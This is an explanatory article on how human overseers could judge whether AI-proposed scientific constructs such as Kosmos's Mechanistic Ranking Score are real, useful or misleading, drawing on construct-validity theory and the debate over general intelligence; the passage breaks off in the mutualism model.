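# How human overseers could validate scientific constructs proposed by AI systems

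## Scientific constructs and the ways AI systems propose them

A scientific construct is a variable that nobody observes directly and that researchers introduce to explain or summarise things they do observe. Examples include intelligence, temperature and social trust. People have long proposed constructs and argued about them, sometimes for decades, and AI systems now propose them too, as formulas, patterns inside a trained network, or named quantities in a written report. An overseer, meaning any person or body responsible for deciding whether to accept or use an AI system's scientific claim, must judge whether the new variable is real, merely useful, or misleading. No established procedure covers that whole task, but psychologists, statisticians and philosophers have developed tests for parts of it, and researchers have tried some of these on AI proposals.

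### Constructs, indicators and measures

Temperature is a convenient example of how the basic terms fit together, and *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) uses it for that purpose. The construct is the average kinetic energy of the molecules in a substance. Nobody sees that energy. People see the reading on a thermometer, which is an *indicator*: an observable quantity that they take as evidence of the construct's level. A *measure* is the whole procedure that turns indicators into a value for the construct, such as reading two thermometers and averaging the results. A *latent variable* is the construct as it appears in a statistical model, where analysts infer its value from the indicators. For two thermometers the model is:

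x₁ = w₁τ + ε₁
x₂ = w₂τ + ε₂

Here τ is the temperature, x₁ and x₂ are the two readings, the weights w₁ and w₂ measure how strongly each reading responds to temperature, and ε₁ and ε₂ are errors specific to each instrument. The model assumes the errors are unrelated, so it attributes whatever the two readings share to τ. If both thermometers hang in direct sunlight, the assumption fails, and the model attributes the sun's effect to the air.

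A construct is separate from its measurements, a distinction that *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) places at the core of measurement theory in the social sciences. The economists Dell and Rambachan divide measurement into three stages in *The Measurement Revolution?* (2026), and AI can contribute to any of them. Discovery is choosing a feature of the world worth measuring, construct definition is specifying the concept precisely enough to apply it, and observation is applying the definition to every case. For example, a researcher might decide that uncertainty about economic policy matters, write a rubric for deciding which newspaper articles are about it, and have a language model apply the rubric to millions of articles. Even if the model followed the rubric perfectly, the rubric could describe something other than uncertainty about economic policy.

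### New hypotheses and new constructs

So far, most contributions AI systems have made to science are hypotheses that use existing constructs. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), an account of AI agents in research (language models with a goal and the tools to pursue it), describes a well-known case. The microbiologist José Penadés and his team had spent most of a decade working out how a family of drug-resistant bacteria spreads resistance, and had not published the answer. When Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist, the company's agent, it returned five ranked explanations within two days. The top one matched the team's own: some of the bacteria acquire tails from viruses and use them to move between host species. That explanation uses only terms that were already in textbooks, and microbiologists know how to look for everything it mentions.

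Someone who proposes a construct adds a term to the language in which hypotheses are written. Nobody could state a hypothesis about entropy until physicists had the concept. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (Cao and Yang, 2026) gives a formal criterion for when adding a term is worthwhile. Across a family of problems, the length of the new term's description plus the total length of the solutions written with it must be less than the total length of the solutions written without it. Some problems that nobody could solve within a fixed search budget must also become solvable. The criterion requires a family of problems because almost any label shortens the description of one dataset.

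Cao and Yang also explain why new constructs are harder to judge than new hypotheses, a difficulty they call the verifier gap. A drug candidate may need years of trials, but researchers know in advance what would count as success. A new construct may have no such standard, because people may be able to state the problems that would justify it only after adopting it. The value of "gene" and "information" became clear through later theories and technologies.

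### Three routes to a construct

In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) traces attempts to automate this step to programs of the 1970s and 1980s, such as Douglas Lenat's AM and EURISKO, which explored how to generate new concepts. King considers the problem of inventing concepts that a system's designers did not specify still unsolved. Current systems approach it in three ways, and each gives an overseer different material to examine.

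A symbolic system searches through combinations of permitted operations and writes an explicit definition. *AI-Newton* (Fang, Jian and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built to rediscover mechanics from simulated experiments. The system defined the mass of a ball by how far the ball stretches a particular spring. An overseer can read the whole definition, including the measurement procedure, and can recompute the value by hand. The overseer still has to find out whether the quantity matters outside the experiments that the designers supplied.

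A network trained to make predictions doesn't define the patterns it relies on, so researchers look inside it afterwards to find them. *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes how Goodfire used a sparse autoencoder (a second network that splits the first one's internal activity into many separate features) to trace a blood test's predictions largely to the lengths of DNA fragments. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, extracted chess concepts from the game-playing system AlphaZero, and Dell and Rambachan summarise a study that named features of defendants' mug shots that predict judges' detention decisions. An overseer can examine which inputs activate a pattern and how heavily the predictions rely on it, but the pattern's name is somebody's interpretation. Goodfire also concedes that its method identifies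 what drives a prediction but cannot settle whether that feature reflects the disease or an artefact of how people collected or processed the data.

A language-model agent names a variable in words and usually supplies a formula or some code as well. Kosmos, an agent that analyses data and reads literature for up to twelve hours at a time, received a dataset on genetic variants linked to type 2 diabetes and, without any instruction to do so, defined a "Mechanistic Ranking Score". Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, give the definition:

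MRS = PIP × (1 + C + E)

PIP is the estimated probability that a variant is responsible for the statistical association in its region of the genome. C counts how many of three kinds of molecular data point in the same direction as the genetic signal. E gives at most two points for evidence that the variant disturbs a site where a gene-regulating protein binds. The highest possible score is therefore 6, and one variant reached it.

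An overseer can inspect the name, formula, code and cited papers in this case. The name is the main hazard. "Mechanistic" suggests that the score reflects how a variant acts in the cell, but the formula multiplies a probability by the number of supporting datasets, weighting each dataset equally for no stated reason. Mitchener and colleagues report that laboratory evidence confirmed the predicted binding sites 3.3 times as often among the highest-scoring fifth of variants as among the lowest-scoring fifth. But that type of evidence also adds a point to the score, so part of the agreement probably follows from the formula.

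King expects the most from combining these routes, so that a language model proposes a concept and a logic program checks whether it is consistent and accounts for the examples. This check filters out incoherent proposals, but King adds that it cannot show that the concept corresponds to a real regularity in nature.

### Real, useful and misleading

A construct is real if it corresponds to an entity, a property or a stable regularity that exists independently of the dataset and method used to find it. It is useful if people predict, describe or decide better with it than without it. It is misleading if relying on it leads people to believe something false, whether because it tracks an artefact or because its name implies more than its measure captures. Cao and Yang's criterion of shorter solutions and newly solvable problems tests usefulness.

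A variable can be useful without naming any one thing. The Mechanistic Ranking Score may well save a geneticist time by putting promising variants at the top of a list, yet it does not measure any single property of a variant. *Real Patterns* (1991), by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, describes the reverse case, the "lost sock center", which is the centre of the smallest sphere that fits around all the socks Dennett has ever lost. It has a definite location and the same metaphysical status as a centre of gravity, but no science has any use for it. Dennett was inclined to call centres of gravity real *because* they are good abstract objects, and a reader who agrees will see less difference between being useful and being real. An overseer still needs to ask both whether a construct is useful and whether it names something real, since a construct can improve predictions in one hospital without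 corresponding to anything that a second hospital would find.

A construct can be misleading even when the scores behind it are excellent. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Asadi and colleagues in which models got top scores on benchmarks of questions about chest X-rays without receiving any images. The models had probably picked up on patterns in the wording. A hospital that bought such a model because it read the score as "ability to interpret X-rays" would have been badly wrong about what the model could do.

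Whether a construct is valid also depends on how people use it. A ranking score that is harmless for ordering a reading list becomes misleading when a clinician treats it as the probability that a genetic variant protects against diabetes.

### Why validation is the slow step

Google DeepMind calls AI agents "conjecture machines". Borrowing Karl Popper's picture of science as conjecture and refutation, the company argues that agents have made conjectures abundant and fairly easy to produce, while refutation is still slow because it depends on physical and institutional processes. Cell lines, for example, take time to grow. Automated laboratories help in some fields, but they are expensive and cannot speed up a chemical reaction. Mathematics is the main exception, because a computer can check a proof written in a formal language.

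One of the company's examples shows that laboratory tests can reveal differences between proposals that argument could not. Gary Peltz of Stanford University drew on a literature review and decades of expertise to pick two existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, and Co-Scientist picked three. All five must have looked reasonable on paper, but in tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's choices showed any benefit, while two of Co-Scientist's did. The Penadés case is less informative about the value of testing, because the team had already spent years gathering the evidence that let it recognise the right answer at once.

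Checking the output of Kosmos can take a lot of work. An average run involves 42,000 lines of code and 1,500 papers. A typical report contains three or four findings with about 25 claims each, and Mitchener and colleagues know of no automated method that reliably establishes whether a claim is accurate, new and important. When they had scientists check 102 statements from three reports, 85.5% of the statements based on data analysis held up, but only 57.9% of those that interpreted results did. The lower figure is more relevant to constructs, because proposing one is largely interpretation. They also note that Kosmos tends to invent unorthodox metrics that are often statistically sound but obscure and hard to interpret.

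Constructs also multiply more easily than hypotheses do. A language model can draft dozens of rubrics for "economic policy uncertainty", each with a slightly different rule for what counts. Dell and Rambachan point out that a researcher who picks among these rubrics is choosing between constructs, not just between ways of measuring one. They argue that economists used to struggle to find any workable measure and now have to choose among many plausible ones, which can support different conclusions.

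Google DeepMind builds such agents and wants governments to fund wider access to them, so its talk of abundance should be read with some caution. Bisht and colleagues accept that agents are useful collaborators, but maintain that current agents are not built for autonomous discovery in the natural sciences. They do not extend this argument to mathematics. People still choose the problem, provide the data and define success. The published literature from which the models learn omits failed experiments and the practical laboratory knowledge that people don't write down. Training on human preferences then moves the models' output towards consensus.

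To test for that last effect, they asked twelve leading models from four providers to propose new hypotheses extending about a hundred published papers. Proposals from different providers were nearly as similar as repeated proposals from one model (0.64 against 0.72 on a similarity scale for the materials-science papers, 0.69 against 0.76 for the biology papers). Taking ten hypotheses from ten models instead of one raised the effective number of distinct ideas only from 2.9 to 3.6 in materials science. Some similarity is expected because the proposals being compared extended the same paper, and the experiment concerned hypotheses, not constructs. Still, the results suggest that many proposals may contain few distinct ideas, and that agreement among several AI systems on a variable is weak evidence for that variable.

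Whether agents can produce fundamentally new categories is less settled. Bisht and colleagues mention Dan Shechtman, who in 1982 observed a diffraction pattern that the accepted theory of crystals ruled out, and they think a statistical model would probably have discarded the observation. Explaining it required a new category, the quasi-periodic crystal. But Shechtman's colleagues were hostile to the finding for years, so the example counts against human judges too. Cao and Yang hold that present systems rarely decide on their own when to expand their vocabulary, though Kosmos's unprompted score is at least a modest counterexample.

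Overseers can leave much of this dispute unresolved. A construct needs checking whether an agent or a person chose the problem, and both camps agree that checking is slow in the natural sciences.

### Who the overseers are

Laboratory scientists see the proposals first and decide which ones to test in the lab. They are also best placed to notice that a variable makes no physical sense. In *Toward an automated science of the mind*, Jagadish, Rmus and colleagues (2026) plan a largely automated cognitive science that could force the invention of "new explanatory primitives". They identify its central risk as "persuasive-looking results that are scientifically hollow". Under their plan, researchers pose the questions, design the languages in which models and experiments are written, and collect the human data used to check everything else.

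Peer reviewers work mostly from the text, which puts them in a weaker position than before. Google DeepMind reports the concern that good writing no longer helps reviewers tell strong work from weak, because anyone can now produce good writing.

Because funders have to commit money before most of the evidence exists, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency ran its own test, described in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026). AI models had up to 24 hours to experiment in five simulated worlds, each with about five invented laws. GPT-5.5 found all five laws of the chemistry world and Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. Neither found more than three in any of the ecology, physics and genetics worlds. These are the best results from three attempts, and the scoring did not penalise false laws, which is a serious omission for an overseer. Rowstron and Chadha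 say they are unsure whether the common criticism that models cannot invent new categories is right, and they invite proposals for experiments that could settle it.

Regulators decide what may be used on the public. Prima Mente, the company behind the Alzheimer's blood test, already had a model that performed well. But according to Goodfire, Prima Mente still had to narrow down the many signals the model might have been using before it could validate specific biomarkers and move towards approval by the US Food and Drug Administration.

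## What it means for a construct to be valid

Construct validity is the degree to which a measure tracks the construct its users take it to measure. Psychologists have argued since the 1950s about what that requires, and especially about whether the construct has to exist. An overseer's answer determines what evidence to ask an AI system for. The question is difficult partly because people use "construct" for two quite different kinds of variable.

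### Shorthand and claims of existence

In 1948 the psychologists Kenneth MacCorquodale and Paul Meehl distinguished *intervening variables* from *hypothetical constructs*. An intervening variable is shorthand for observed relations. For example, the expected value of a gamble is the chance of winning multiplied by the payoff, and there is nothing more to know about it than those two numbers. A hypothetical construct is a claim that some unobserved entity or process exists. The attractiveness of the gamble is a hypothetical construct if it refers to a state of the gambler that leads to the bet. *On the “Strength” of Behavior* describes the difference as "surplus meaning", because only a hypothetical construct means something beyond the observations from which researchers derived it.

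Intervening variables and hypothetical constructs need different evidence. For an intervening variable, an overseer checks that the arithmetic is right, that the relations it summarises hold, and that the summary saves somebody effort. No experiment could show that expected values do not exist. For a hypothetical construct, these checks are necessary but not sufficient, because they would give the same results if something else had produced the data. The overseer also needs evidence about what the construct claims beyond the summary, for example from observations that were not used to define the variable, or from a study of how the entity affects the instrument.

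Researchers often switch from one kind to the other without noticing. Psychologists who study learning use "response strength" to describe behaviour, where it has no apparent advantage over "probability" or "rate", and then use it to explain the same behaviour. *Psychology's Questionable Research Fundamentals* identifies a similar mistake in research on reasoning, where researchers define reasoning ability as performance on a test and then use the ability to explain the performance. Such mistakes are easy to make because psychologists use "construct" both for a concept and for the real thing it refers to, as *Rhetoric of psychological measurement theory and practice* points out.

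It is easy to make the same slip with AI proposals. Judging by its formula, Kosmos's Mechanistic Ranking Score is an intervening variable, which only summarizes the quantities used to calculate it. All its surplus meaning, the suggestion that it measures something beyond those quantities, comes from the word "mechanistic".

Suppose an AI agent analyses the records of patients who had major surgery at one hospital and reports a variable it calls "recovery reserve". It calculates this from how many hours a patient's heart rate, blood pressure and temperature take to return to normal after the operation, with fewer hours giving a higher score. Patients with low scores stay in hospital longer than others of the same age who had the same operation. As an intervening variable, recovery reserve is only an average of three durations. But the agent describes it in its report as a bodily capacity to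 recover from strain, which a person would have before surgery, or even if they never needed it.

### A place in a network of laws

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, dealt with tests of traits such as anxiety, for which psychologists had no accepted standard to compare scores against. They imagined a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. If the test is used only to predict sweating, the correlation needs no further interpretation. But if someone claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, a rival explanation is that it measures academic ambition, and other results become relevant. The other results in the example fit a theory of anxiety but not a theory of ambition. The scores correlate 0.45 with ratings of tenseness by people who know the student, 0.55 with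 the loss of mental efficiency caused by painful electric shocks, and hardly at all with social class or career aims.

This illustration assumes that a construct is defined by its *nomological network*, the set of lawful relations that link it to other constructs and to observations. These laws may be statistical, and at least some must involve something observable. A measure is valid to the extent that its observed relations match the ones the network predicts. Procedures with nothing in common can therefore measure the same construct. Physicists cannot use the same instrument to measure the temperature of the sun and of a gas in a room, but they call both temperature because one theory covers them.

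Validity comes in degrees on this account, and Cronbach and Meehl showed how to put rough limits on it. Suppose that creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and that a test intended to measure creativity correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. The square of a correlation is the share of variation that two measures have in common, so at least 0.40² = 16% of the reliable variation in scores has nothing to do with creativity, which leaves at most 84% that does. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory problem that calls for some creativity, then 0.60² = 36% is a lower limit on creativity's share. This limit is tentative because the test and the problem may share something other than creativity.

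Cronbach and Meehl also gave a real example of a construct that no single outcome could stand in for. Psychologists had built one scale of a personality questionnaire, the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, from the answers of hospital patients diagnosed with psychopathic personality. Later studies found high scores among professional actors, pupils who later dropped out of high school, and hunters who had carelessly shot someone. Cronbach and Meehl believed that any clinician familiar with the scale would have guessed these results, but they challenged readers to write a short description of behaviour that covered both the hunters and the actors. The clinicians' guesses would have depended on a sketchy theory of the disposition behind the scores. A sceptic might add that a disposition defined loosely enough to cover both groups could cover many others.

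To defend recovery reserve in this way, the agent would have to write down the construct's network. It might predict that reserve is lower in people with a weak grip, that low reserve also slows recovery from pneumonia, and that reserve is unrelated to the day of the week a patient arrived. If these predictions hold, an overseer can provisionally accept the construct. Provisional acceptance is the most that Cronbach and Meehl offered, since they wrote that a construct "is at best adopted, never demonstrated to be 'correct'".

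A failed prediction is harder to interpret, because the measure may not track the construct, the theory may be wrong, or the study may have been a poor test of either. Researchers may revise the measure or the theory, but Cronbach and Meehl required them to test the revision on new data, normally before publishing it. This rule is more important for AI agents than it was for psychologists in 1955, because an agent can rewrite its theory in seconds to fit its latest results.

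The main objection to the account is that networks in young fields contain too few relations to identify a single construct. Many different variables will satisfy two or three relations. Denny Borsboom, a Dutch psychologist and the account's best-known critic, gives the example of defining intelligence as whatever goes with more general knowledge and less criminal behaviour, a description that also fits plenty of things other than intelligence. Cronbach and Meehl had conceded that an incomplete network leaves a construct's meaning "disturbingly loose", but they argued that networks grow. When they wrote, the neutrino had fewer accepted properties than the electron, and physicists did not abandon it for that reason.

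This reply is fair for a research programme with decades ahead of it, but it is less helpful to an overseer, who often has to decide while the network still has few relations. An agent can also supply a long list of predicted relations that it chose because it had already seen them in the data. Such a network would look rich even though those data could not have contradicted it.

### An argument from score to use

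Cronbach and Meehl remarked in passing that "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, who both worked on educational testing, made this idea central to their accounts of validity. In 1989, Messick defined validity as an overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support the conclusions and actions that people base on scores. Kane turned this into a procedure in which the people who propose a measure set out every inference that leads from the raw observations to the final decision, and then they and their critics examine each one.

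In this account, validity applies to the interpretations and uses of a measure, so the same measure can be valid for one purpose and invalid for another. Validity is also a judgement about evidence, so it can change as new evidence comes in. Evaluators need to settle whether the construct exists only if the proposed interpretation includes that claim.

For recovery reserve, the chain might have four steps. First, nurses' readings yield a score. Second, the score describes how similar patients will do next year as well as how they did last year. Third, differences in scores reflect differences in a bodily capacity. Fourth, patients with little of that capacity should have extra physiotherapy. Each step needs its own support, and the third needs the most. A manager who only wants to forecast how many beds will be free next week can leave out the last two steps, and the evidence for the first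 two may be enough. Messick's version also includes the social consequences of using the score.

The objection is that people can stretch or shrink an argument until it fits the evidence they have. Borsboom illustrates this with a spoof test whose only item is "write down a number between 70 and 130". The proposed interpretation is that the scores measure no psychological attribute. Studies would support that interpretation very well, but the test would still be worthless as a measure. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, adds that the account explains little about what the construct itself is, since it concentrates on what people infer afterwards.

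A defender can reply that narrowing the interpretation of a score also limits how the score can be used. Someone who stops claiming that a score measures "bodily capacity" and claims only that it "predicts length of stay" can no longer use it to justify prescribing physiotherapy. Stating the chain of inferences openly lets readers see that the claim has been narrowed. Kane also accepted that claims about theoretical constructs, unlike claims about observable attributes, usually need the support of a nomological network. This answers part of Freiesleben's complaint by drawing on the rival account.

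The reply works only if someone holds the proposer to their original interpretation. A language model can write a fluent argument for almost any interpretation of a score, so an overseer should write down the interpretation and the intended use before the agent presents its evidence.

### Existence and causation

In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) proposed a much simpler definition. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. Under this definition, networks and arguments may help people find out whether a test is valid, but they are not part of what validity means.

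Borsboom's argument assumes that measurement has a direction, from the world to the instrument, which correlation lacks. The example is a thunderstorm. The loudness of the thunder and the brightness of the lightning would rise and fall together almost perfectly, because both depend on the strength and distance of the discharge, but a microphone still doesn't measure brightness. A valid measure can also fail to correlate with what it measures. If a set of rods are all exactly the same length, readings from a metre stick cannot correlate with length, because length does not vary, but the stick is still a valid measure of it.

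On this account, validity is all or nothing, so a noisy thermometer is a valid but poor measure of temperature. The causal claim is about differences between people. The agent would have to show that differences in reserve between patients produce differences in how fast their readings return to normal, but not that Mrs Smith's reserve caused her particular score.

The account does not apply to some variables. Socioeconomic status, as researchers usually calculate it, combines salary, education and neighbourhood. These components make up a person's status, which does not cause them in the way that heat causes mercury to expand. Borsboom calls this indexing rather than measurement, and holds that the choice of components is a matter of convention and usefulness. The Mechanistic Ranking Score is an index in this sense. Recovery reserve might be one too, if heart rate, blood pressure and temperature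 settle through separate processes with no common source.

There is reason to expect AI systems to produce many indexes. Indicators of a single attribute must correlate, because that attribute drives them all. But an indicator that largely repeats the others adds little to a prediction, so a search for the best predictors will tend to favour indicators that carry separate information. Borsboom concludes that tests optimised for prediction will usually measure several things at once. An agent that found recovery reserve by searching for whatever best predicted length of stay would have had the same tendency. The three durations would be better evidence of a single capacity if they rose and fell together, though a shared artefact could also produce that pattern.

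Critics object that the causal account does not explain how to show that an attribute exists. An overseer who asks whether recovery reserve is valid learns that it is valid if it exists and affects the readings, but this is roughly what the overseer was trying to find out. Borsboom and colleagues would answer that the account only defines validity, a property that a test has or lacks, and that finding out whether a test has it is a separate task, called validation. In their view, the older accounts went wrong by confusing the two. For validation, they recommend studying the processes through which the attribute affects the score, instead of its relations with other attributes.

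That advice is more useful than the objection implies. Someone following it in the hospital would try to find out how a heart rate gets into the record.

### Where the verdicts differ

Suppose somebody does find out, but only after the agent's predictions have all held in new records. Low scores go with a weak grip and slow recovery from pneumonia, and are unrelated to the day of admission. Then a nurse points out that the hospital sends its frailest patients to wards where staff take readings every eight hours instead of every four. Staff on those wards notice a return to normal later, so their patients get low scores regardless of how quickly their bodies return to normal. Frail patients also recover slowly, for many reasons. When the overseer compares patients on the same reading schedule, recovery reserve predicts nothing.

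On the causal account, the score was never a valid measure of a bodily capacity, even in the months when every prediction came true. On the nomological account, the overseer was right to adopt the construct during those months but now has a conflict to resolve. The obvious course is to drop the measure, though the overseer could keep the idea of recovery reserve and look for a better measure of it. On the argument-based account, the case for physiotherapy fails, but the bed forecast remains justified as long as the hospital keeps its schedules and its way of assigning patients to wards.

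The accounts can also disagree in the opposite direction. If the capacity is real and causes the readings, but the agent wrongly predicted a relation with grip strength, the failed prediction counts against the construct on the nomological account, at least until someone repairs the theory. On the causal account, the measure was valid all along, though nobody yet had good reason to believe it.

The causal account is about what is true, while the other two are largely about what people are entitled to conclude from their evidence. An overseer can act only on evidence, but whether extra physiotherapy helps a patient depends on what is true. The 1948 distinction should therefore come first. If the agent offers recovery reserve purely as shorthand for three durations, the discovery about the wards only limits where the shorthand is useful, but if the agent claims that recovery reserve is a bodily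 capacity, the same discovery removes the evidence for it.

### Whether the case for networks carries over

Freiesleben, a philosopher at LMU Munich, has made the fullest recent case for the nomological account in connection with AI. That case concerns capabilities, such as reasoning, that researchers attribute to language models based on benchmark scores. Not all of Freiesleben's reasons apply to constructs that AI systems propose about the rest of the world.

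In this procedure, researchers first write down a network for the capability and build a benchmark for each narrow task within it. They then check whether scores across many models show the relations the network predicts, and resolve any conflicts. For reasoning, Freiesleben takes the network from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human cognitive abilities, in which a general factor accounts for the correlations among broad abilities. Reasoning scores should rise with working memory scores and be independent of emotional intelligence. Some studies suggest that language models combine very high reasoning scores with very low working memory scores, a mismatch that researchers would have to explain.

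One of Freiesleben's reasons is that the causal account demands too much. It is unclear what it would mean for a language model to have reasoning as an inner attribute, beyond behaving in ways that resemble human reasoning. Researchers who look inside models have mostly found mechanisms for narrow tasks and concepts, such as addition or the Golden Gate Bridge. Talk of capabilities can still help people describe and predict what a model does, and Freiesleben thinks that is enough to justify it.

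This reason applies poorly to medicine and the natural sciences. Whether patients differ in some bodily capacity is an ordinary empirical question, and doctors who want to treat that capacity need the answer. The reason applies better to social and psychological constructs. Maul et al. (2015) argue that attributes such as "college readiness" seem far less likely than temperature to have fixed relations with other attributes or to act as causes in networks of laws, because they depend on particular cultural and historical conditions. But that doubt also affects the nomological account, which needs relations stable enough to test.

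Freiesleben also answers the complaint about thin networks. Psychologists struggle to test the same people on dozens of constructs, but running more benchmarks on the same language model is easy, so networks for language models can become rich. An agent working on hospital records seems to be in a similar position, since it can correlate recovery reserve with hundreds of other recorded variables in minutes. But those variables come from the same wards, staff and software, and a fault in the records can affect all of them. Evidence from outside the records, such as a grip test on people who have never been patients, takes about as much work to collect as it did before.

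Freiesleben also starts from a theoretical network that psychologists spent decades building, partly so that "reasoning" keeps roughly the meaning people give it when they talk about each other. A really new construct has no such network to borrow. If recovery reserve fits neatly into existing theories of frailty, it may just be another name for frailty.

This also makes conflicts harder to resolve. When benchmark scores and theory disagree, Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because benchmark design is still immature, unlike the psychological theory. Cronbach and Meehl compared a failed prediction to an undependable bridge between a test and a theory, which nobody can use until one end stands on more solid ground. When one AI agent has proposed the construct, the measure and the theory together, neither end is on solid ground, so the overseer has to tie the construct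 to a well-established theory or measure it in a way that people already trust.

Freiesleben replies to Borsboom that if a causal structure exists, it will produce systematic correlations, so agreement with the network is at least a necessary condition for validity. This is roughly right, but there are exceptions, and they are likely to occur in hospitals. If doctors already recognise patients with little capacity to recover and give them more care, the extra care can cancel the effect of that capacity on length of stay, so the two will be uncorrelated even though the capacity is real.

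The requirement that somebody write the network down still applies. Listing in advance what recovery reserve should and should not be associated with takes an agent little effort, makes it say what it means by the term, and gives the overseer predictions that can fail. Freiesleben also mentions proposals to treat the three accounts as complementary, with networks supplying the theory, arguments covering practical use, and causal claims added where the evidence allows. But a construct that doctors intend to act on needs the causal claim, because treating a capacity that does not exist would at best waste the patient's time.

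## Why good fit does not show that a construct exists

To support the claim that a construct exists, an AI system can most easily supply a statistical model that includes the construct as a latent variable and fits the data well. Good fit shows that the data are what we would expect if the construct exists, but it does not rule out other explanations that predict the same data. Psychologists have argued about this problem for more than a century in the case of general intelligence, so the rival explanations for that construct are unusually well developed.

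### One factor behind many tests

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that scores on different mental tests correlate positively, so that people who do well on one tend to do well on the others. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues note in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006) that the pattern holds for many kinds of task and in many populations. Spearman explained it by a single quantity, the general factor or *g*. He proposed that every test draws to some degree on *g*, and also on something specific to that test.

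Steiger, in *Factor Analysis in the 1980's and the 1990's*, illustrates common-cause reasoning with house fires. Fires that bring more fire trucks also do more damage because big fires cause both, and among fires of the same size the correlation disappears. Spearman's model applies the same reasoning with *g* in place of fire size, but nobody has measured *g*.

Each test has a *loading*, λ, which is its correlation with *g*. If *g* is the only thing the tests share, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings:

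rᵢⱼ = λᵢ × λⱼ

Four tests with loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 therefore have six correlations: 0.56, 0.48, 0.40, 0.42, 0.35 and 0.30. Real data might not fit the model, because four loadings have to reproduce six correlations. Spearman checked the fit by multiplying pairs of correlations that together involve all four tests. The model requires these products to be equal, and here 0.56 × 0.30, 0.48 × 0.35 and 0.40 × 0.42 all equal 0.168.

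A one-factor model cannot be checked with only three tests, because three loadings can reproduce almost any three positive correlations exactly. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence for the model. The imaginary hospital score "recovery reserve" had three indicators, so an agent could have reported a perfectly fitting one-factor model whether or not patients' bodies had any such reserve.

Steiger writes that the early factor analysts found the method almost magical because it let them test whether a variable could exist without observing it. The test establishes only that the variable could exist, not that it does. Van der Maas and colleagues accept *g* as a summary of the correlations but consider its status as a psychological quantity far more controversial. Spearman thought of it as mental energy. Later candidates include processing speed, working memory, brain size and the efficiency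 of nerve cells, but researchers have not agreed on any as the single cause. The dispute is over whether *g* is a hypothetical construct or only an intervening variable.

### The same correlations without a general factor

*A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009) reports that another British psychologist, Godfrey Thomson, realised as early as 1914 that the data did not require Spearman's interpretation. Thomson supposed that the mind contains many small elements, which he called bonds, and that each test draws on a random selection of them.

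Suppose there are 10,000 elements. Each one varies from person to person, independently of all the others, and a test score is the sum of the elements that the test uses. The four tests use 64, 49, 36 and 25 per cent of them. The first test then uses 6,400 elements and the second 4,900, and by chance they should have about 64 per cent of 49 per cent in common, which is 3,136. Because the elements are independent, the covariance of two scores depends only on the elements they share, and the variance of each score depends on how many elements it contains. The correlation is therefore:

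r₁₂ = 3,136 / √(6,400 × 4,900) = 3,136 / 5,600 = 0.56

In general, if the tests use proportions pᵢ and pⱼ of the elements, the correlation is √(pᵢ × pⱼ). The same formula gives the correlations for the other five pairs.

| Tests | One general factor | Elements shared | Thomson's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 | 3,136 | 3,136 / 5,600 = 0.56 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 | 2,304 | 2,304 / 4,800 = 0.48 |
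| 1 and 4 | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 | 1,600 | 1,600 / 4,000 = 0.40 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | 1,764 | 1,764 / 4,200 = 0.42 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 | 1,225 | 1,225 / 3,500 = 0.35 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | 900 | 900 / 3,000 = 0.30 |

More data of the same kind would not help to choose between the two columns. The psychologist Raymond Cattell, who studied under Spearman, recalled feeling "something near panic" when he learned of Thomson's result.

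*A Gaggle of g's* (Tredoux, 2025) derives the same formula but argues that the alarm was unnecessary and that Thomson only replaced one *g* with thousands of smaller ones. Thomson had argued that the laws of probability alone produce Spearman's pattern. Tredoux replies that they do so only if every element can contribute to every test, which already makes each element a small piece of general ability. The proportion of elements that each test draws on also plays the same role as the test's loading on *g*, and it depends on the test, not on chance.

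The arithmetic partly supports Tredoux. The total of each person's 10,000 elements correlates 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 with the four tests, and the correlations between the tests vanish when that total is held constant. So a variable that satisfies Spearman's model does exist in Thomson's world. But it is an index, as socioeconomic status is an index of salary and education, and it causes nothing. Two people with the same total can have quite different strengths, and a drug that improved one element would affect only the tests that use it.

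In 1950 Thomson offered a compromise, writing that the disagreement would disappear if people admitted that factors were only statistical coefficients, perhaps no more real than a cost-of-living index. He dropped the offer from the next edition of his book a year later.

### Abilities that help each other grow

Thomson's elements are independent of each other. In the model that van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006, abilities start out independent and become correlated because each helps the others to develop. For example, a better short-term memory helps a child learn better strategies for solving problems, and better strategies make more efficient use of memory. They call this *mutualism*, and they borrowed the mathematics from ecology:

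dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is a person's level of ability i, aᵢ sets how fast it grows, and Kᵢ is the limit it would reach by itself, which might depend on the size of some part of the brain. The weight Mᵢⱼ is the help that ability i gets from ability j. Growth stops when each ability equals its own limit plus the help it receives:

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

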